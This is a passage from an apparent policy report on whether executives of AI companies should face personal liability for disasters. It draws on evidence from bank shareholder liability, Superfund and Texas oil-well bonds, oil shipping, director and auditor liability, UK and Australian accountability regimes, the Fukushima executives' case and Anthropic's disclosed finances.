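Unlike the victims of an AI accident, depositors could also protect themselves by moving their money or demanding more interest. When Moody Currier, a shielded president in New Hampshire, wanted to expand the Amoskeag National Bank, he had to raise its deposit rate to 6%. Strangers injured by an AI system have nothing to withdraw, so personal liability would not make them any less watchful, and the drawback that Anderson and colleagues identified would not apply. But personal liability would also have to work without the pressure that depositors put on bankers.

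The harm from a bank failure is also easier to cover, because depositors cannot lose more than the bank owes them. The City of Glasgow Bank's shortfall was about three and a half times its reported equity, and the shareholders were able to pay it, though most were ruined. After an AI disaster as large as the earlier $1 trillion example, even a rule as harsh as Glasgow's might leave most victims without compensation.

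Harsh rules may also be hard to keep after a disaster. Britain moved away from unlimited liability for bank shareholders after the Glasgow failure, and the United States began to repeal double liability in 1933, when many shareholders had just received bills they could hardly afford. Lloyd's brought in companies with limited liability, and Jackson reports in *Insurance Times* that its council later decided to phase out unlimited Names. Much of the sympathy went to passive investors. Donors in Britain gave almost £380,000 to a relief fund for the Glasgow shareholders, while *The Economist* reported complaints that the directors' prison sentences were too short. A rule aimed at the people who control an AI company might therefore survive a disaster better than one aimed at all its shareholders.

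## Polluting and oil industries when liability could be escaped

People who live beside a toxic landfill or an abandoned oil well are more like the strangers an AI accident might injure than bank depositors are, because they usually have no dealings with the company responsible. Changes in American pollution and oil law have made it easier or harder for companies to avoid compensating such people, and economists have measured how the companies responded.

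### Parent companies after the Bestfoods decision

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studies how parent companies' liability affects pollution by their subsidiaries. Under Superfund, the American hazardous-waste statute, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can charge the owners or operators of a polluted site for cleaning it up, even after the site has closed. Cleaning up a site on the agency's priority list costs $43 million on average, but some claims run to billions. For example, the EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, but the company went bankrupt and the agency recovered only a fraction.

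When a subsidiary cannot pay for a clean-up, the EPA may try to collect from its parent. Until 1998, its chances depended on where the plant was. In seven of the 11 regional circuits of the federal appeals courts, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, and in three of those, the power to control it was enough. In the other four circuits, a parent was liable only if the court could pierce the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. It held that a parent is liable only if it ran the polluting facility itself or a court can pierce the veil. Appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and setting general policies are not enough.

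The decision gave parent companies new protection in seven circuits and changed little in the other four. Akey and Appel therefore used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how emissions changed in the two groups. Suppose emissions rose by 10% at plants in the seven circuits and by 3% at plants in the other four. They would attribute the difference of seven percentage points to the decision, because a national trend would have affected both groups. They also adjusted for changes at each parent company and in the use of each chemical.

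In the five years after the decision, the affected plants released about 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. Emissions into air and water, which Superfund clean-ups rarely deal with, did not clearly change. Ground pollution did not rise at plants without a parent company, so a local economic boom is an unlikely explanation. The result holds when any one of the 11 circuits is left out.

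The extra pollution came from weaker prevention. Akey and Appel found that affected plants became 15% to 17% less likely to reduce pollution by improving their production processes, for example by modifying equipment. Output and employment did not clearly change. This makes sense if the cost of preventing pollution is mostly fixed, because avoiding a fixed cost does not make each additional unit cheaper to produce.

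Shavell's model predicts that the decision should matter most when a subsidiary is likely to run out of money, since a solvent subsidiary pays for its own clean-up. The data fit this prediction. Ground emissions rose by about 9% at plants that were slower than average to pay their suppliers, and did not rise at the others. The effect was also larger when the parent was close to financial distress.

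Among publicly traded companies, the increase was concentrated in those whose executives earned more when the share price became more volatile, as holders of stock options usually do. This is the study's only evidence about individuals' incentives. It suggests that executives whose pay rewards risk make more use of the company's protection from liability, but Akey and Appel urge caution because the plants in these subgroups also differed in other ways.

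An increase of 5% to 9% is modest, but other environmental laws still applied to these plants while they were operating. A similar change in liability might have a larger effect on AI developers if they faced fewer other safety rules.

### Bonds for Texas drillers

Texas, by contrast, made liability harder to escape. Oil companies are supposed to plug a well at the end of its life, because an unplugged well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. If the company goes out of business first, it leaves an "orphan" well that the state may have to plug at public expense. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a 2001 law that required Texas drillers to post a bond or provide similar cover. Under a typical bond, an insurer promises to pay the state if the driller does not.

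Many drillers were far too small to pay for the damage. In the online appendix, Boomhower estimates that an orphan well causes about $120,000 of damage, though the estimate depends on strong assumptions about groundwater. A fifth of Texas operators had annual revenue under $27,000. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

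The requirement took effect for each firm at its next licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare the output of firms that needed a bond with that of similar firms that did not need one yet. The table shows the share of firms already producing before 1997 that left the industry in each 12-month period starting in March.

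| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002, when the rule took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Among the smallest 80% of firms, output fell by about 5% when the requirement began to apply to them. In the year the rule took effect, the smallest 60% of firms also transferred 12.8% of their most productive leases to other operators, compared with 3.9% in the years before and after. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests this production may have done society more harm than good. But a bond costs more than the harm it is expected to cover, because the insurer has its own expenses, so the rule may also have driven out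 some firms worth keeping.

Environmental outcomes improved substantially. The number of wells abandoned by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25% per lease. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

The evidence on blowouts and violations is weaker than the evidence on output, because it mainly compares Texas before and after the law. Boomhower checked several of the results against neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such change. This reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51% and slightly raised the estimated increase in the share of firms leaving the industry, to about 7.5 percentage points.

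The earlier models suggested that personal liability might fill dangerous companies with people who had little to lose. In Texas, the firms with the worst environmental records tended to leave, probably because every firm now had to have insurance and insurers charged risky firms more. A rule that only allowed owners to be sued after an accident would not have screened out risky firms in this way.

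The bonds did not solve the problem permanently. In 2015, they covered only one-sixth of Texas's clean-up costs (Pulitzer Center, 2021). By April 2026, Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells, 37% more than a year earlier (Oil & Gas Watch, *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow, contaminating land and water*, 2026). Cowan estimates that plugging and cleaning up the state's orphan wells would cost $202 million (*Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*, 2026).

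### Selling a well before it needs plugging

A large company can avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling the well to a smaller company. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026), Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that wells with low revenue were especially likely to change owners, and that the buyers tended to be companies with lower revenue. The study covers hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023.

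*Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), an NBER summary of a study, reports that about 8% of wells change operators in a typical year. Five years after a transfer, wells that had stopped producing were five percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that had not changed hands. The gap was larger when the buyer was small.

An innocent explanation for some of these sales is that a small company may have lower costs and be able to keep an old well going for longer. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production. But lower costs do not explain why wells that had already stopped producing stayed unplugged. Sellers may also have chosen to sell the wells that were hardest to plug, in which case the sale would not have caused the whole difference.

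ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes a company called Remnant, which took over several hundred old wells in Texas and New Mexico. It filed for bankruptcy within four years, and its leaders moved assets and liabilities between companies they managed. Bankruptcy protected the executives from the environmental liabilities. Personal liability for unplugged wells would have been harder to avoid this way, because the same people ran the different companies.

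### Small companies in hazardous trades

Stricter liability may encourage companies to hand dangerous work to others. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards such as workplace exposure to toxic substances, which may cause disease only decades later. A large company that keeps the work in-house will probably still exist when the victims sue, but a small company hired to do it may have closed by then or have no money left.

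In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins argue that changes to liability rules in the early 1970s gave companies a reason to spin off hazardous activities. They examined how many small corporations entered different sectors between 1967 and 1980. As Brooks (2002) reports in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, they concluded that the incentive to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20%. If that is right, stricter liability moved dangerous work to companies that could not pay, which partly defeated its purpose.

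The estimate is indirect, because a count of new companies does not show who hired them or why. Later evidence also gives less cause for pessimism. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared states that adopted strict liability for pollution at different times, and found that it made toxic releases less frequent and severe. This result depends on allowing for the possibility that states adopted strict liability because of their pollution problems. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown, so dangerous work could have moved to existing small firms without the wave of new companies that Ringleb and Wiggins described.

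Brooks cites other research that supports the idea that companies shift risk. For example, petrochemical companies hired contractors to train and supervise some workers in safety, although the companies were often better placed to do it themselves.

### Oil shipping after the *Exxon Valdez*

The *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the basic federal liability limit for a spill from $250,000 to $10 million and let states set stricter rules. Many coastal states set no limit. Industry observers predicted that the major oil companies would stop carrying their own oil and instead hire small operators with old ships and few assets.

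The major companies did the reverse. Brooks found that their share of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States rose from 29% in 1989 to 62% in 1990 and 67% by 1996. The amount they carried more than doubled in the first year, even though total shipments fell slightly. In the United Kingdom, where the law had not changed in the same way, the major companies' domestic shipments of crude rose by only 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year.

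Brooks explains this with a model in which a contractor's lack of assets both helps and endangers the company that hires it. Suppose a shipment is worth $100,000 if it arrives safely, and an accident destroys that value and causes $1 million in other damage. Careful shipping costs $10,000 and has a 1% chance of an accident. Careless shipping costs $2,000 and has a 2% chance. An oil company that can pay the full damages will ship carefully, for an expected profit of $79,000.

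A contractor with only $500,000 will be careless, because it can lose no more than that. The oil company cannot see how careful the contractor is, so it cannot simply pay for better care. The two companies together still expect to make $86,000, because the victims bear half of the $1 million in damage from an accident. Hiring the contractor is therefore profitable if the oil company is safe from lawsuits. But if a court might make the oil company pay the rest of the damage, the contractor's carelessness could cost the oil company money too. The oil company does better by shipping the oil itself if the chance of having to pay is above 70%, or above about 57% if the damage doubles to $2 million.

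Oil companies had good reason to think they would have to pay for spills. Some states extended liability to cargo owners, and courts could hold a company responsible for a contractor it controlled. A spill would also damage the reputation of the company that owned the oil. Companies that still hired independent ships set up costly inspection programmes.

Brooks also considered whether the major companies had to do their own shipping because independent operators left. Few independents left, and there was no lasting rise in what they charged. But the liability limits and the chance of being held liable for a contractor increased together, so Brooks cannot separate their effects. The timing is also a little puzzling. The major companies' share of shipments doubled in 1990, although the act became law only that August and their share of the American tanker fleet stayed at about 31% until 1991.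 They may have acted after the spill in anticipation of the act, but such a sudden jump deserves some caution.

Spills from tankers and barges fell from an average of about 3.7 million gallons a year in 1982–88 to about 0.8 million in 1991–96. Liability cannot explain the whole decline, because the act also required oil companies to switch to double-hulled ships, and safety standards and inspections became stricter.

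Some companies still tried to shield their assets, many by moving their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names unrelated to the parent's. Exxon Shipping became Sea-River, and Texaco removed its name from its 31 tankers. Exxon gave the new law as one reason for the name change but denied trying to avoid liability. A company could therefore bring its shipping back under its own control while trying to keep the liability in a subsidiary.

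Differences between oil spills and toxic exposure may explain why Brooks reached such different results from Ringleb and Wiggins. A spill is visible immediately, and investigators can usually find out whose oil it was. A disease that appears 30 years after exposure is much harder to trace, and the contractor responsible may no longer exist. Stricter liability is more likely to keep dangerous work inside a large company when victims can still hold that company liable after it contracts the work out.

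### How an AI developer could move the risk elsewhere

An AI developer could put a dangerous project into a subsidiary with very little money. The parent could still choose the subsidiary's directors and set its testing budget, which the Supreme Court treated as normal oversight in *Bestfoods*, though courts might apply different standards outside Superfund. Testing a model before release is mostly a fixed cost, as pollution prevention was at the plants that Akey and Appel studied. If developers responded as those plants did, weaker liability would reduce testing but have little effect on how many people used the model.

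The developer could instead hire a small contractor to run risky experiments or operate AI agents for customers. Brooks's results suggest it would have little reason to do so if it expected to pay for the contractor's accidents anyway. But in the shipping example, the oil company can pay whatever the contractor cannot. Once the damage exceeds what the developer and contractor own together, additional damage gives the developer no further reason to keep the work in-house.

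A developer that publishes a model's parameters so that anyone can run it, known as an open-weight release, could pass the risk to people it has never met. The developer cannot inspect them as an oil company inspects a tanker, and many could not pay for a serious accident. If only users were liable, publishing the model would free the developer from paying for misuse. If the developer remained liable too, it would have a reason to keep the model on its own computers, much as the oil companies took over more of their own shipping. But that could also prevent useful research by outsiders, so holding both liable might not be better overall.

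The harms in these industries are mostly frequent and moderate compared with the AI disasters that people fear most. Texas insurers could learn from the records of thousands of operators, and an orphan well that causes $120,000 of damage is well within an insurer's means. Even after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Exxon could afford about $2 billion to restore the environment. These studies are good evidence that companies take less care when they can leave others with the cost, but they do not test how a company responds to a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. None of the legal changes targeted executives' own property, so we mostly have to infer how they affected individual decisions.

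Personal liability would be harder to escape through a subsidiary, but only if it fell on whoever controlled the decision. If the law named the chief executive of the company that released the model, a developer could give that title to someone with few assets and keep making the decisions elsewhere. If it named only people who had helped run the project, senior executives would have a reason to stay away from its safety work. Brooks describes a case in which the main evidence that Standard Oil controlled its contractors' training was that it had given them safety manuals.

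LoPucki's proposal to hold controllers liable would avoid the first problem. To avoid the second, the rule would have to cover people who had the power to stop a release, whether or not they used it. Three circuits applied a similar test to parent companies before *Bestfoods*. Akey and Appel found that pollution rose after the decision by about the same amount in those circuits as in the four that had required actual control, so the broader test had probably not deterred much more pollution. A broader test would still make it harder for executives to escape liability by staying uninvolved. In an AI company, it could cover a founder who had a controlling stake but no position at the subsidiary that released the model.

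## Modern rules that hold managers and professionals personally responsible

The pollution and oil cases changed what companies owed, while other modern rules apply to directors, auditors, bankers, and food and drug executives as individuals. Many of these people could lose their savings or go to prison under those rules, but very few do.

### How seldom directors pay

*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) identifies 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors (board members with no management job) of American public companies paid damages or legal costs themselves. Shareholders filed 3,239 federal securities suits between 1991 and 2004 alone, and more than half of those had settled by the end of 2004. Court records rarely show whether a director, a company or an insurer paid a settlement, so the study drew on news reports, court decisions, and interviews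 with insurers, brokers and senior lawyers at 91 law firms.

Ten of the 13 cases involved oversight failures, and in nine of those ten the company was insolvent. WorldCom's 12 outside directors paid the most, $24.75 million in total, or about $2 million each. WorldCom had listed assets of about $115 billion before it went bankrupt. Enron's outside directors paid $14.5 million.

Directors usually have several kinds of protection against having to pay claims from their own savings. Many company charters waive damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal or dishonest ones. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, has allowed these clauses for directors since 1986 and for some officers since 2022. The clauses bind only the company and its shareholders, so they would not stop a stranger injured by an AI system from suing.

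A solvent company can usually indemnify directors who acted in good faith. The main exception is a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, so an indemnity would only return the money to the directors, and Delaware law forbids it. D&O insurance can cover those damages, and it can also pay when the company is bankrupt.

Black and colleagues describe cases in which directors' liability insurance was missing or did not pay. Ramtek, a Silicon Valley graphics company, had none, and two of its directors paid $300,000 between them, plus legal fees. Some Silicon Valley companies went without insurance because they hoped to attract fewer lawsuits. Fuqua Industries had insurance, but its insurer went bankrupt. In other cases, the insurer refused to pay, saying the company had lied in its application.

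Only one of the 13 payments followed a trial. In that case, the Delaware Supreme Court found in 1985 that the directors of Trans Union had sold the company without informing themselves properly. The case settled for $23.5 million, of which insurance covered $10 million. The buyer paid the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity, and the chief executive made the donation for several who would have struggled to afford it. Delaware's legislature soon allowed the charter clauses described above, which removed most of the threat of personal liability. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors* finds that directors rarely pay in other countries either, although the law differs greatly, and attributes this to political and market forces.

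These findings are a poor guide to what would follow a catastrophe. Black and colleagues conclude that a well-insured director is at serious risk of paying personally only when the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed its insurance, the legal claim is strong, and the people most at fault are rich. An AI disaster that ruined its developer would meet the first two conditions. The study also leaves out executives, who may be more exposed. At Independent Energy, a British company that collapsed after a fraud, the former chief executive paid most of a $2 million personal settlement.

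### Audit partners who gained protection

Before 2001, most large British audit firms were partnerships with unlimited liability. Suppose the partners had $50 million invested in the firm and a court awarded $150 million against it. They would lose the $50 million and might have to pay the other $100 million from their personal assets, even if only one of them had been careless. From 2001, a firm could become a limited liability partnership (LLP). The partners would still lose the $50 million, but only the careless partner's personal assets would be at risk.

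Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, explain that this protection could make audits either worse or better. Partners have less reason to check one another's work, but each has more reason to do their own work well, because a careful partner can no longer lose personal assets through a colleague's mistake.

The study covered almost 393,000 audits by 95 audit firms, 38 of which became limited liability partnerships between 2001 and 2008. It compared how each firm changed after it switched with how the others changed over the same years. It measured audit quality by the share of audits in which the auditor qualified its approval of the accounts, and by statistical signs that a client had manipulated its profits.

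| Measure | Change after a firm became an LLP |
|---|---|
| Qualified approvals | no significant change |
| Signs of manipulated profits | no significant change |
| Audit fees for similar clients | no significant change |
| Number of clients | no significant change |
| Publicly traded companies as a share of clients | up 0.6 points, from an average of 1.6% |
| Share of fees from publicly traded companies | up 2.7 points, from an average of 5.8% |
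| Clients' debts relative to their assets | up 4 points, from an average of 79% |

In Shavell's terms, the firms took as much care as before but moved into riskier activity. Publicly traded companies are riskier clients because more people rely on their accounts and can sue over them. An AI company whose leaders gained similar protection might test each model as thoroughly as before but release models that are more dangerous.

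The partner at fault remained liable throughout, so the result does not show that personal liability is useless. Lennox and Li contrast it with a study of China by Firth and colleagues, which found that unlimited partnerships were more likely than limited corporations to qualify their approval. The difference may arise because a corporation also protects the careless partner, although Lennox and Li suggest that weaker institutions in China may matter too. Together, the studies suggest that it does little harm to protect uninvolved colleagues, but that protecting the person who signs may be riskier.

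Both studies measure ordinary audits, so they would probably not detect a firm that kept its average quality steady while becoming slightly more likely to miss an enormous fraud. The British firms also chose whether to become LLPs. Of the 11 unlimited firms that answered a questionnaire, eight said they wanted to keep their own accounts private, which an LLP cannot do. Their partners apparently thought the danger to their homes was small enough to accept in return for privacy.

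Liquidators in Hong Kong rarely include individual partners in lawsuits, according to an Insurance Journal (2026) report on the failed Chinese property developer Evergrande and its auditor, PwC. The authorities had already fined PwC's mainland partnership 441 million yuan and suspended it for six months, but those penalties applied to the firm.

### Weaker liability in Nevada

In 2001, Nevada went further than Delaware by protecting both directors and officers from damages unless they had committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Donelson and Yust (2014) used a difference-in-differences design to compare companies incorporated in Nevada with those incorporated elsewhere, and found that the Nevada companies' market value and operating performance fell after the change.

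This suggests that the threat of lawsuits had restrained managers even though they seldom paid. However, managers who want protection may choose Nevada, so some of the difference could reflect the kind of company that incorporates there. The study also measures losses to shareholders, but a manager who saves money on safety may make shareholders richer at the expense of strangers. Stronger shareholder lawsuits would help prevent managers from wasting shareholders' money but might do nothing to prevent them from spending too little on safety.

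### Naming the responsible executive

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers, who could say that a committee had decided or that nobody had told them. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, tries to assign responsibility in advance. Regulators must approve the people in the most senior jobs. Each of these people has a written statement of responsibilities, and banks also keep a map of how responsibilities are divided, so that someone is responsible for every important activity.

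If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the manager responsible for that area, but it must prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began. Neither the firm nor an insurer is allowed to pay a fine that the Financial Conduct Authority imposes on the firm's staff, whereas American directors usually avoid paying because their firm or an insurer pays for them.

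The regime has produced few penalties against senior managers. One concerned a decision much like releasing an AI model. In 2018, the bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready to run the system, and regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. Abarca's fine was small compared with the harm, but such a published finding can also damage a career.

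The Prudential Regulation Authority's own evaluation in 2020 was favourable, and most of the firms it surveyed said behaviour had improved. This is weak evidence, because the firms were describing themselves to their regulator and banks had gone through many other reforms since the crisis. In July 2025, the Treasury and the regulators proposed to simplify the regime and reduce its cost to firms, while keeping the principle that named people are responsible for specific activities.

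Australia introduced a similar regime for banks in 2018. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced it in 2024 and has covered insurers and pension funds since 2025. Senior executives must take reasonable steps to prevent serious problems in their areas and must deal openly with regulators, who can disqualify them. Firms must hold back at least 40% of an executive's bonus for at least four years, unless the bonus is small, and must cut it if the executive breaches these duties.

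A responsibility map would make it harder for an AI developer to give an important title to a figurehead. A regulator can also use a regime like this after a near miss, when the company still exists and there is no catastrophe to pay for. But someone first has to decide what counts as reasonable steps, and AI regulators have far fewer rules and past failures to draw on than banking regulators, who have decades of both.

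### Conviction without intent

American food and drug law can punish an executive who neither took part in a violation nor knew about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, over rodents that inspectors found in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had delegated the problem to others. Under the Park doctrine, prosecutors need to prove only that an executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. The executive can raise the defence that prevention was impossible. Park was fined $250, but a first offence can carry up to a year in prison.

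In 2015, a court sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster to three months each over eggs that caused a national salmonella outbreak in 2010. Prosecutors did not show that either man knew the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

The doctrine resembles the rule suggested earlier for AI companies, which would cover anyone with the power to stop a release. But prosecutors use it sparingly, so its effect on safety is hard to measure. It also depends on a clear violation, such as contaminated food. An AI law would have to define an equivalent, such as releasing a model without completing a required test.

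### Pay that a company can withhold or reclaim

A company can punish an executive without a lawsuit by cancelling a deferred bonus before paying it. It can also reclaim a bonus it has already paid, which is called a "clawback", but this is harder because the executive may have spent the money or moved it to a relative.

After staff at Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts customers had not asked for, the bank's board took back about $69 million from former chief executive John Stumpf, far more than any director paid in the WorldCom case. But Wells Fargo remained solvent, and its board had reason to show regulators and customers that it was acting.

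Since 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to reclaim executive bonuses based on accounts they later corrected. They must do so even if the executive was not at fault, and they may not indemnify the executive. The rule is hard to escape, but only an accounting error triggers it, so it would not apply to an accident caused by an AI model.

How long a company should hold back pay depends on how long the harm takes to appear. British regulators shortened the deferral period for senior bankers to four years in October 2025. Four years might be long enough for a bad loan to come to light but too short for a slow-acting hazard. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the company and wipe out the deferred pay anyway, a rule that cancels that pay adds no deterrence. Such a rule helps most with smaller failures that the company survives.

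### Defensive behaviour

People who fear personal liability may protect themselves instead of the public. They may refuse important jobs, keep records mainly to defend themselves, or avoid writing down anything that could be used against them.

There is some evidence for the first objection. Black and colleagues report that fear of liability has long been a leading reason for candidates to turn down board seats, even though directors hardly ever pay. This disproportionate fear strengthens the objection, because a small increase in liability could drive away many good candidates. But it also means that the threat of liability can influence people even if courts seldom impose it. These studies did not compare candidates who accepted with those who refused, so it is unclear whether boards became worse.

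The audit evidence is a better test. An auditor who fears a lawsuit can add an unnecessary warning when approving a company's accounts. If unlimited liability had caused many such warnings in Britain, they should have become rarer once firms gained protection, but Lennox and Li found no such change. The firms did take on a larger share of publicly traded clients, so they may have turned some away before. Whether that was too cautious depends on how risky those clients were.

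A test of reasonable steps encourages paperwork. Some of it is useful, because an engineer's written warning is harder to ignore than a spoken one and easier for an investigator to find. The TSB case suggests that regulators look beyond the paperwork, since the bank had received assurances from its supplier and Abarca's failing was not examining them closely enough. It is harder to prevent people from staying silent about problems, though the Park doctrine and the Australian duty to deal openly with regulators both make silence less useful to them.

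### The Fukushima executives

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and three reactors melted down. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives of the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), to pay 13.3 trillion yen, which Fortune (2022) put at $97 billion. *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses*, a 2025 AFP news report, describes the award as probably the largest in any Japanese civil suit.

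Shareholders brought the case on TEPCO's behalf, so the money would have gone to the company. The appeal judgement, published by Courts of Japan, divides the sum into 7.1 trillion yen for compensating victims, 4.6 trillion for decontamination and 1.6 trillion for decommissioning and contaminated water. If each of the four had owned $25 million, together they could have paid about 0.1% of the sum.

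The former chairman, Katsumata Tsunehisa, died in October 2024 during the appeal. All but one of his heirs renounced their inheritance, and the remaining heir accepted it on the condition that Katsumata's debts be paid only from the estate.

The dispute was mainly about what the executives should have foreseen. In 2002, a government earthquake research body concluded that a major tsunami-causing earthquake could strike anywhere along the deep trench off Japan's north-east coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. TEPCO's engineers later used this assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. The buildings of the four southern reactors stood on ground only 10 metres high.

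On 10 June 2008, the engineers presented the figure to the deputy head of the nuclear division. They said that keeping the water out might take a wall about 10 metres high on top of the existing ground. The figure surprised everyone who had not already seen it. The deputy head asked for more studies and did not decide whether to build anything.

The District Court considered the assessment scientifically credible. *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, by the law professor Yoichiro Hamabe, reports that the court held that the possible scale of the damage gave the executives a heightened duty of care, and criticised them for delaying action by at least two years while others evaluated the risk further. The court found that a fifth executive had also breached his duty but did not make him pay, because his breach began around July 2010 and it was not sufficiently clear that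 action from then on would have prevented the accident.

The Tokyo High Court reversed the decision on 6 June 2025. Under Japanese law, a nuclear operator must compensate victims even if it was not at fault, but a director owes the company damages only for breaching a duty. The High Court weighed the severity of a nuclear accident against TEPCO's obligation to supply electricity, about 23% of which came from its two Fukushima plants. It also held that the directors had a duty to act only if the danger was foreseeable enough. *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (JURIST, 2025) reports that the court found the 2002 assessment an insufficient basis for concluding that it was.

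There were real reasons to doubt the assessment. Cabinet Office officials had objected to publishing it because they thought the evidence was too weak to justify large investments. The research body later graded its confidence in both the location and the probability of such an earthquake as C, the third of four grades. The engineers told the deputy head that the assessment had no clear basis but could not be ruled out scientifically. Their main argument for using it was that the regulator's experts would insist on it.

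But seismologists surveyed in 2004 put, on average, 60% of their confidence in the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 40% in the view that it could not happen off Fukushima. An executive who accepted those weights would have thought the warning was probably right.

The engineers had also shown the deputy head a graph of probabilities, produced by a method that was still experimental. It implied that a tsunami would reach the higher, 13-metre ground at another reactor once in 100,000 to one million years. At that rate, a loss of 13.3 trillion yen has an expected value of 13 million to 133 million yen a year, or at most about $1 million. An enormous sea wall could easily look like a waste of money on those figures, but an error in the estimated probability would change the answer completely. An AI executive might face the same difficulty if a safety team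 reported a tiny but very uncertain chance of disaster.

The District Court's approach fits the models earlier in the report better, because it requires more precaution as the possible harm grows. The High Court did consider severity, but it would not impose a duty based on a warning it found too uncertain. When harm is heavy-tailed, much of the expected loss may come from events that experts still dispute, so a strict foreseeability test will often excuse executives who fail to prevent them. Under a looser test, however, a court that knows which of an executive's many warnings came true may exaggerate how convincing it looked at the time.

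The case also shows how personal liability can make it harder to establish what happened. In February 2008, a manager gave TEPCO's leaders slides showing that the expected tsunami height would rise from 5.5 metres to at least 7.7 metres. The executives denied that he had explained this, and the High Court did not believe them. The manager told prosecutors that the executives had also approved a plan to respond. The court rejected this claim, partly because prosecutors had questioned him as a suspect and he may have wanted to reduce his own responsibility.

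Criminal charges failed as well. Prosecutors declined to bring the case, but a review committee twice voted to override them. *News Watch*, published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, reports that the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal of two former executives in March 2025. Civil claims require less proof, but Hamabe notes that Japanese shareholders rarely bring them because they cannot force a company to hand over documents. The Fukushima shareholders could rely on facts that the disaster had made public.

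They have appealed to the Supreme Court. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, a review from March 2026, lists the High Court's reversal as the latest decision. Hamabe supports the District Court and doubts that its approach would stop directors from pursuing profits. He also reports the High Court's comment that, now that one such accident has occurred, TEPCO's current directors might deserve to be held liable for another. Such liability would give nuclear executives a stronger reason to prevent a second Fukushima, but it would do little to deter the first catastrophe of a new kind, which is the main concern with AI. A rule could avoid this problem by punishing executives for missing a required safety test or ignoring a deadline to resolve a warning, since a court could establish either without deciding whether the disaster was foreseeable.

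## What AI developers could pay and what insurers cover

The case for making individuals pay is weaker if AI companies can pay for the harm. Outsiders knew little about these companies' finances until Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts.

### Anthropic's cash and its bills

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). It has since announced the sale of 956 million new shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Together, these sums total about $237 billion,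 nearly 12 times the assets of the $20 billion developer in the earlier illustrations.

Anthropic also has large bills. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but an operating loss of $567 million. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months.

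Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts. From 2027, it can end a deal with SpaceX at 90 days' notice (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). Other contracts oblige it to pay whether or not it uses the computers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion and says it cannot cancel most of them.

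These commitments could leave less for accident victims. Lawsuits take years, and a company that lost its customers after a disaster would still have to pay its suppliers. The $70 billion due in the first year could reduce Anthropic's cash to $167 billion before any court had ruled. If the company then went bankrupt, victims and suppliers would each receive the same fraction of what they were owed, because American bankruptcy law generally treats accident victims like other creditors who hold no collateral.

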